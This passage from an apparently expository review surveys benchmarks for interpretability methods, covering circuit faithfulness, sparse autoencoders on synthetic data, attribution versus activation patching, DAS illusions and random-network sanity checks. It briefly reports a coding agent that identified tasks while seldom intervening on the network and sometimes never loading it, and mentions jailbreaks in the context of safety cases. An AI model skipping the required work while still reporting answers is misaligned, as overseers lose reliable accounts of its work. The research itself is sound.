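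where *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two distributions are. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, swapped parts of known circuits for other components to create rivals of the same size. They then checked whether faithfulness preferred the circuit that gave the network's own answer more often on new inputs.

On one network, which swaps neighbouring items in a list, the result depended almost entirely on the replacement values. When these came from other inputs, faithfulness scores were higher for the wrong circuit in 1% of comparisons between the known circuit and a rival. With zeros, this rose to 72%, and the circuits with the higher scores agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often. Some of this may come from InterpBench's training, which never used zeros. But Geng and colleagues found an error rate of 56% with zeros on a circuit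 from an ordinary language model, so the problem isn't only an artefact of that training. A better search procedure would not help, because it would still select the circuit with the highest score.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find the circuit in these small networks won't give faithful results on a large language model. Success is less informative, since a method may work only because the networks are simple. ACDC did at least as well on the compiled networks as on the semi-synthetic ones in nearly all cases when scored on components, and in all but five when scored on connections.

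Failing a test can tell us more about a method than passing it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a method has a 50% chance of being sound before the test, that sound methods pass 95% of the time, and that unsound ones pass 60% of the time because the networks are easy. A pass raises the probability that the method is sound to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

This reasoning holds only if the known circuit is easier in every way that matters to the method. EAP's poor result shows how this condition can fail. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained them to near perfection, and EAP depends on gradients. Other researchers had already criticised EAP, so the verdict may be right, but we can't tell from this test whether the method or the training was at fault. If training quirks like this meant that a sound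 method passed only 70% of the time, a failure would lower the probability that the method is sound from 50% to 43%, which is hardly any evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders on data with known features

InterpBench's networks have too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into a dictionary of features. Researchers therefore skip the network and generate artificial activations from features they have chosen:

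*a* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c*<sub>*i*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*.

Each *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of one feature, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is its strength (zero for most features at any moment), and *b* is a constant. The autoencoder receives only *a* as input and should recover the directions.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) encoded 16,384 features in lists of 768 numbers, with about 34 features active at a time. They gave the features some of the structure they expect in language. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only if a more general one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". They trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 entries each, reasoning that real autoencoders also have fewer entries than there are features to capture.

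They gave each entry an F1 score as a detector of the feature it matched best. F1 combines precision *P* (how often the feature is present when the entry is active) and recall *R* (how often the entry is active when the feature is present) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples of each feature averaged 0.974. Matching Pursuit autoencoders rebuilt the activations most accurately but were poor at finding the true features. They seemed to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

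In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between how well autoencoders rebuild activations and how well they find features. They encoded 3,200 features in activations of 100 numbers each and gave each autoencoder as many entries as there were features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a closely related type recovered 3 of the 3,200.

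Both studies give good reason not to accept accurate reconstruction as evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. They are less useful for choosing an autoencoder, because the type that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank first, Matryoshka, is one of the three that recovered 7–9% in the other study. The two benchmarks differ in their data and in how they score recovery, and nobody knows which is closer to a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that they can't know how many features to include or how strongly to correlate them, but they argue that an autoencoder that fails on data built to suit its assumptions is very unlikely to work on a real model. I give that argument some weight, but part of the shortfall arises because 4,096 entries have to account for 16,384 features.

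Synthetic features can also expose faults in the scores that researchers use on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench data and a perfect one built from the true features. One widely used score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the entries linked to gender. On this score, the perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another score, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation (−0.03) at its standard setting with how closely the entries matched the true features.

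A third score, sparse probing, tests how well a few entries can identify a concept. It did correlate with how closely an autoencoder's features matched the true ones, but almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on the simplest version of the task, so that version barely distinguishes between them.

It is hard to defend a score that ranks a perfect answer below imperfect ones. The correlations are weaker evidence, because the one for spurious correlation removal ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the artificial data. But at some settings, both failing scores also fell during training on activations from a real language model, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

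### Can language models explain a known circuit?

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. Because each component corresponds to a variable in a program, Khan and colleagues could label its role. In the fraction network, the feed-forward layer is labelled an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator".

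A language-model agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it records activations, proposes a role, then writes and runs code to test the proposal by intervening. On the fraction network, one agent proposed that the feed-forward layer detected "x". It planned to swap the layer's activations between "x" and other tokens, to see whether the outputs changed as if the token itself had been swapped. After testing, the agent assigns each component to one of five role categories, describes it in words, and identifies the task the network performs. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

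| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct role category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Scores on the role categories somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best agents received little more than half the available credit on them. The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but had more trouble designing an experiment that tested the whole proposal or getting the code to run.

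Identifying the task is weaker evidence of interpretability, because an agent can sometimes guess the task from the five examples. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task as often as the same model did with the procedure, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 cases it never loaded the network.

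Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Nobody had written a program for this circuit, so they first had to work out the roles of its ten components with their own interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose descriptions had scored highest on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it assumed that a component helped to produce the answer when its activations only pointed to it. Ten components are too few to rank the agents, but no one would have expected this result from Gemini's benchmark scores.

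## When can an experiment on the model itself be the benchmark?

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanisms nobody designed. They estimate a component's effect with a method that needs little compute, then intervene on the component and measure the effect directly. This is the closest that interpretability comes to LaLonde's test. Activation patching plays the role of random assignment, and an approximation called attribution patching plays the role of the observational estimator.

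*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with a model that correctly completes sentences about the locations of famous landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

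Let *M* be a score for the output, such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If the component's activation is *a* on the Colosseum prompt and *a* + δ on the Eiffel Tower prompt, activation patching measures

Δ = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*).

Every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, since each neuron has a separate activation for every token. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient instead:

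Δ̂ = ∇*M*(*a*) · δ.

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients, give an estimate for every component at once.

The two methods target the same estimand on the same network and prompts. For a given pair of prompts, the measured effect has no sampling error, unlike LaLonde's estimate of $886.

### Why the gradient can mislead

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a patch can make a large one. Suppose the score depends on a component through *f*(*a*) = tanh(*a*), an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1 and −1, and the patch moves *a* from 3 to 0. The true change is tanh(0) − tanh(3) ≈ −0.995. The gradient at 3 is 1 − tanh²(3) ≈ 0.0099, so attribution patching predicts 0.0099 × (−3) ≈ −0.03 and misses nearly the whole effect. If the patch instead moves *a* from 0 to 3, the gradient at 0 is 1 and the prediction is 3, about three times the true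 change.

Kramár and colleagues found this problem in attention heads that put nearly all their weight on one token. They also found that effects can cancel. Suppose a patch directly lowers the score by 3 but raises it by 2.5 through its effect on later components. The true effect is −0.5. If the gradient overstates the increase by 20%, the estimate is −3 + 3 = 0, and the researcher overlooks the component.

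Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient along the path from the old activation to the new one:

Δ = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇*M*(*a* + *t*δ) d*t*.

This is exact with the full integral, but in practice researchers use a handful of points. In the tanh example, the gradients at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0.027, 0.181 and 0.786. Their average times −3 is −0.994, which is almost exactly right. The drawback is that each component now needs several gradient calculations of its own. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the computation at about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

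They propose a correction that takes less compute. It adds a curvature term, ½δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*. In the tanh example, this changes the estimate only from −0.03 to −0.12, because the curve's slope and curvature are both close to zero at 3. Splitting the patch into several shorter steps and correcting each one works better.

### Approximate effects against measured ones

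Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

| Task and model | Attribution patching | Curvature correction | Same, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
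| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, GPT-2 | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 8% | 4% | too costly |
| Facts, Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 51% | 49% | too costly |

The corrections work well for names but barely help for facts. On Gemma, the two most elaborate estimates agree closely with each other but not with the measured effect. This is odd, because both should approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows. Without activation patching, a researcher might have taken their agreement as evidence that they were right, the same mistake Imbens and Xu warn about in job-training data.

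An error of 18% can change a conclusion. One attention head in GPT-2 that helps detect repeated names ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging an estimate as doubtful when the curvature term is large relative to the estimate. On Pythia-410M, this caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although almost two-thirds of the flags were false alarms.

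The approximation can also fail altogether. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching in models that control robots. For one model, π0.5, it finds no significant correlation between their results (*r* = 0.089). For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

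Researchers can deal with some of these errors by making a limited number of exact measurements. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank the components, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This removes false positives but doesn't find components that the ranking missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the effects of any it missed.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact measurements to estimate attribution patching's bias and subtract it. In the paper's GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and each component's error was similar from prompt to prompt. On a fact-completion task, corrections learned from some prompts cut the error in average effects on other prompts by 75% to 79%. An economist could do the same only if the bias in estimates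 of a programme's effect stayed the same from town to town. The correction applies to one task in one model, so a new task needs new measurements.

### Do accurate effects lead to good circuits?

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP, which applies attribution patching to connections. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates correlated weakly with the measured effects (*R*² = 0.27). EAP still recovered circuits better overall than ACDC, which uses exact patching. But both methods were scored against circuits that people had worked out by hand, and on InterpBench ACDC did better than EAP.

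Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a larger benchmark on ordinary language models. Its circuit track covers the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, with four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. MIB scores a submitted circuit by its faithfulness, using values from a different prompt for everything outside the circuit. Let *m* be the model's preference for the correct answer, *N* the whole model, *C* the circuit and ∅ an empty circuit. Faithfulness is then

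*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)].

A circuit with *f* = 1 has the same preference as the whole model, and one with *f* = 1.5 has a stronger preference. Whether the second circuit is better depends on the purpose, so MIB has two scores. Both use circuits *C*<sub>*k*</sub> of many sizes, where *k* is the share of connections kept:

- the circuit performance ratio, ∫ *f*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>) d*k*, rewards circuits that do the task well;
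- the circuit–model distance, ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>)| d*k*, penalises any departure from the model's behaviour, so 0 is best.

The table shows some of the distances. Its last column gives the area under the ROC curve (higher is better) on an InterpBench-style network with a known circuit.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Known circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
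| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

EAP with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across both scores. Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but much worse than its own approximation elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also measures the effect of replacing one connection at a time, whereas a circuit leaves out thousands at once. If either of two connections can do the same job, replacing one changes little, and a method that ranks connections by their separate effects may discard both. The effect measured by exact patching is therefore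 the right benchmark for estimates of that effect, but not for claims about a circuit.

MIB also avoids a weakness of LaLonde's data, whose answer has been public for decades. It keeps a private test set, and researchers upload their circuits for scoring. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition using MIB, with eight circuit methods from three teams. One team got the best circuit performance ratios by averaging the scores of several methods. Another team resampled the data and discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign. It obtained very low distances on most of the tasks it entered, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.13 for a standard method. There was no overall winner, and many entries for the larger models are missing.

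A high score shows where a computation takes place, at least for the tested prompts. Khan and colleagues point out that it doesn't test explanations of what the components do.

### Finding a variable inside the activations

MIB's second track tests more specific claims, such as that certain activations hold the carried digit in an addition. If that claim is right, copying those activations from a sum with no carry, such as 30 + 47, into the model's run on 17 + 25 should make it answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted result.

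The simplest method swaps the whole list of activations at some position. Others swap selected neurons (here, single numbers in the list), selected principal components, or selected features of a sparse autoencoder, and learn the selection from examples. Distributed alignment search (DAS) goes further and uses the examples to learn new directions in the space of activations. These are the average scores across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

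| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city | Carried digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned directions (DAS) | 78% | 69% | 52% |
| Neurons | 57% | 64% | 52% |
| Principal components | 65% | 65% | 47% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 56% | 64% | 41% |
| Everything | 49% | 52% | 35% |

DAS led on the first two variables and tied with plain neurons on the carried digit. Its lead is expected because it is the only method of those compared that fits its directions to the variable being tested. Sparse autoencoder features were disappointing. They did no better than plain neurons, although researchers train autoencoders to find meaningful units. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders and tested them only on variables that people had chosen beforehand, so the features could still be useful for discovering something unexpected.

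The low scores for the carried digit are harder to interpret. The methods may have failed to find it, or the model may add numbers some other way and have no such variable. An intervention can confirm that a proposed variable works as predicted, but when every method scores low, MIB has no ground truth to show whether the variable exists.

In the later competition, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised the average score on continents from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such functions are flexible enough to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. The method may learn to compute the variable itself, in which case a successful swap doesn't show that the model has it.

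### A part with more effect than the whole

DAS can produce a similar problem even with a single direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a sentiment direction in a small Qwen model reading film reviews. Copying this direction from a negative review into a positive one moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire final state.

The effects of perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the score by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2. DAS usually trains on an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it finds directions whose effects the rest of the state would normally offset. A larger effect is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence that researchers have isolated a concept, though they often read it that way. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match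 the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess over that effect disappeared. MIB's percentages can hide the excess because they count only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

In an extreme case, replacing the whole component has no effect. Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a component has only two numbers, (*x*, *y*). The first, *x*, is 1 on Eiffel Tower prompts and −1 on Colosseum prompts, but no later part of the network uses it. Later parts do use *y*, but *y* is 0 on both prompts. Replacing the Colosseum values, (−1, 0), with the Eiffel Tower values, (1, 0), therefore doesn't change the answer.

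Now patch only along the direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The formula is

patched activation = *a*<sub>*B*</sub> + (**v**·*a*<sub>*A*</sub> − **v**·*a*<sub>*B*</sub>)**v**,

where *A* is the Eiffel Tower prompt and *B* the Colosseum prompt. The two projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2**v** = (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The later parts of the network receive *y* = 1 and may well answer "Paris". The direction combines a number that tracks the landmark but has no effect with one that has an effect but normally never changes. Makelov and colleagues call the second a dormant direction, and the result an interpretability illusion.

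They found a case in GPT-2. On the name task, DAS found a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributed almost nothing. They argue that such directions probably exist in every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate a feature. The same mechanism could explain why researchers can edit a fact in a model by changing weights where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

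Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. The example can also be read as a component holding two real signals about the landmark that cancel, since patching along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1). Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly. The experiment alone can't show which reading is right, because both predict the same results.

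Researchers can at least screen for the problem by comparing the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole state. In the example, the first is 1 and the second is 0. Researchers can also remove the part of the direction that later components don't read. In the example, this leaves (0, 1), and a patch along it does nothing because *y* is the same on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching altogether. On the same task, they found another direction for the names' positions in the stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that write and read it.

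### Unusual states and backup components

The state (0, 1) in the example never occurs in normal use. Patching a whole component can also create such a state, since an attention head may carry information about Paris while the rest of the network is processing Rome. The measured effect is then correct for a state the network would never enter on its own. Setting activations to zero is riskier, because the component may never take that value. Mueller and colleagues therefore score MIB submissions using replacement values from other prompts, chosen to differ in the relevant respect, so that each value is realistic even if the combination may not be.

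Patching can also make an important component look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that disabling a component in a large language model can cause later, normally inactive components to take over part of its function. Suppose a head contributes 3 points to the correct answer's score, and a backup supplies 2.5 points when the head is disabled. Disabling the head would then lower the score by only 0.5 points. Something similar happens in a training experiment if the people who lose the lottery enrol in an equally good course elsewhere. The experiment correctly measures the effect of winning a place, but provides little evidence about the value of training.

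One remedy is to disable the head while holding the later components at their original values, which would reveal the full 3 points. Another is to disable the head and its backup together, but a researcher who doesn't know which component is the backup has to search for it, and 100 components make 4,950 pairs. In a safety case, finding that disabling a component did not change the model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the component is uninvolved. Positive results also have limits. Joshi and colleagues note that changing a model's refusals by intervening at some layer doesn't establish that the same intervention would work against new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

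### Changing the text instead of the network

Researchers can avoid unnatural internal states by changing the input and leaving the network alone. To measure how much an applicant's education affects a model's assessment of a CV, for instance, they can change the education and run the model again. But they also have to decide what else in the CV should change, because a person with a different education would probably have had different jobs.

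Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, settle this by writing down a causal model first. For each of three tasks (screening CVs, detecting diseases from forum posts, and predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses), they specify which characteristics influence which others, with random noise for each. They draw a set of characteristics, and GPT-4o turns it into a text. To make the counterfactual, they change one characteristic, keep all the noise the same, recalculate everything that depends on the change, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same outline and background details. For a text *x* and its counterfactual *x̃*, the true effect on a model *f* is

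*f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*),

the change in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The causal model doesn't have to be true of real nurses or applicants, because the aim is to measure how the model under study responds to the texts.

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. Several of the methods use matching, much like Dehejia and Wahba's. They look for an existing text that resembles the original but differs in the characteristic of interest, then compare the model's outputs on the two texts. The error column gives the average distance from the true effect. The next column shows how often a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect on an answer's probability, and the last shows how often it correctly identified which of two characteristics mattered more overall. Guessing should give about 0.5 in both of these columns.

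| Method | Error | Correct order, single texts | Correct order, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching, network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Matching, predicted probabilities of all characteristics | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching, predicted characteristics | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching, network without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
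| Counterfactual texts written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Erasing a characteristic from the activations (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Scoring directions in the activations (ConceptSHAP) | – | – | 0.41 |

The last two methods, the only ones that work on the internals of the model they explain, did poorly. The comparison is a little unfair to LEACE, because Toker and colleagues could apply it only to the disease task and to models with public weights. Still, users have no reason to trust the explanations of a method that orders effects no better than chance.

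The success of matching also calls for caution, because the texts available for matching came from the same causal model and text generator as the test texts. This made close matches easier to find than they would be among real CVs. In an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, which used restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand, counterfactuals written by language models beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating a human editor, who changes a few words in a short review, but less good at working out everything else that would have been different. Both benchmarks measure a real change in a model's output, but they rank the methods in opposite orders because they define that change differently.

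## Do methods find explanations where there is nothing to find?

A null network lacks the mechanism a researcher is looking for, usually because its weights are random. Running an interpretability method on one is like LaLonde's placebo test, which checked for an effect of job training on earnings from before the training. If the method gives similar results for a random network and a trained one, those results are not evidence of anything the trained network learned. Several popular methods have failed this test, though critics have found faults in the test.

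### Saliency maps on scrambled networks

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images. It scores each pixel by its effect on the network's answer and shows the scores as a picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made these maps for trained image classifiers. They then replaced the classifiers' weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and made the maps again.

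The plain gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, gave different maps once the weights were random. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, did too. An edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using the network, produces pictures very similar to these maps.

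Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, had mixed results. Both multiply gradients by the image itself, so the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, which someone judging the maps by eye would have missed, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were included.

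In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorise them. If a saliency map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the real labels, it can't be explaining how images relate to their labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit in a network trained on random labels.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images confounds the first test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation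 highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed. The plain gradient also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

A method can also pass the test without explaining the network. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the test rewards any map that changes. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for independent random noise. A method that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would therefore score very well.

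Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the upper layers shouldn't change an accurate map completely. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so the lake should stay blank before and after randomisation. They compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the regions a map marks as important and measures how the network's answer changes. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods on the blurring test, reversing their ranking under randomisation. When every layer is random, the objection about noise still applies, but the one about lower layers doesn't.

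### Probes and control tasks

Probes have a similar weakness, because a classifier can learn a task from activations that contain little more than the identity of the input. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might just memorise that "walk" is usually a verb.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The control accuracy is then subtracted from the real one:

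selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than probes with several layers, at similar accuracy on parts of speech.

Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe's accuracy was about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answer to a random task. Activations usually identify the word, and in a control task the word determines the label, so a capable probe can learn which label goes with each word.

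The control therefore has to rule out the particular shortcut that worries the researcher. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. Patches from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by averages of 0.28 and 0.26 in area under the ROC curve for the two models.

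### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input), and others randomised those too.

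They scored the features as researchers commonly do. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, such as "words about measurement". A language model then receives new texts with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A high score means the explanation predicts the feature's activity.

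For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the scores fell nearly to chance, so the scores were not high for every input. The smallest models, however, showed a gap in scores between trained and random weights, in line with an earlier study of one-layer transformers.

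The explanations of the random networks' features may well have been correct. Many of these features were active on only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues found this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens, which the usual score doesn't capture. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found features the model learned to compute, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

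It is less clear why random networks give such readable features. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any one sentence, and that random layers preserve or strengthen this sparsity. They found some support for both in small experiments.

A different null leaves the language model unchanged and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues, whose tests on artificial data were described earlier, also ran this kind of test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each entry is active, and its decoder holds the direction each entry adds to the rebuilt activations. They froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

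The version with limited movement nearly matched full training. It explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%, and scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. It was also about as good at editing facts, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about what language Parisians speak.

I think this comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the directions could still change considerably during training. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner null, and full training did improve on them. With frozen random directions, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variation, and its editing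 score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.73 after full training.

One test failed even against this stricter null. It measures how well the single best dictionary entry identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and entries with random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained entries. Gemma's dictionary has 73,728 entries, so some will track almost any concept by chance.

### The dead salmon

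Neuroscientists encountered this problem in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers so many places that some will match the emotions by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after randomising all of its weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, reduces each layer's activations to their principal components, and tests whether each component correlates with the sentiment of the reviews. Many correlations pass the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, but about 10 out of 200 unrelated quantities would pass by chance. The paper deliberately omits the standard correction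 for multiple tests, and states that it would probably remove these results.

A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and no such correction removes that finding. A random network's activations still depend on the words in the review, and words such as "dull" indicate its sentiment.

The paper therefore proposes comparing a result with random networks rather than with guessing. The researcher runs the whole method on *B* random versions of the network and calculates

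*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose a probe predicts sentiment correctly for 70% of 1,000 sentences, half of them positive. Guessing would give 50% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the probe is more than 12 standard errors above chance. But if the same kind of probe averages 66% on 20 versions of the network with random weights, then 16 of the 20 points above chance are available without training the network.

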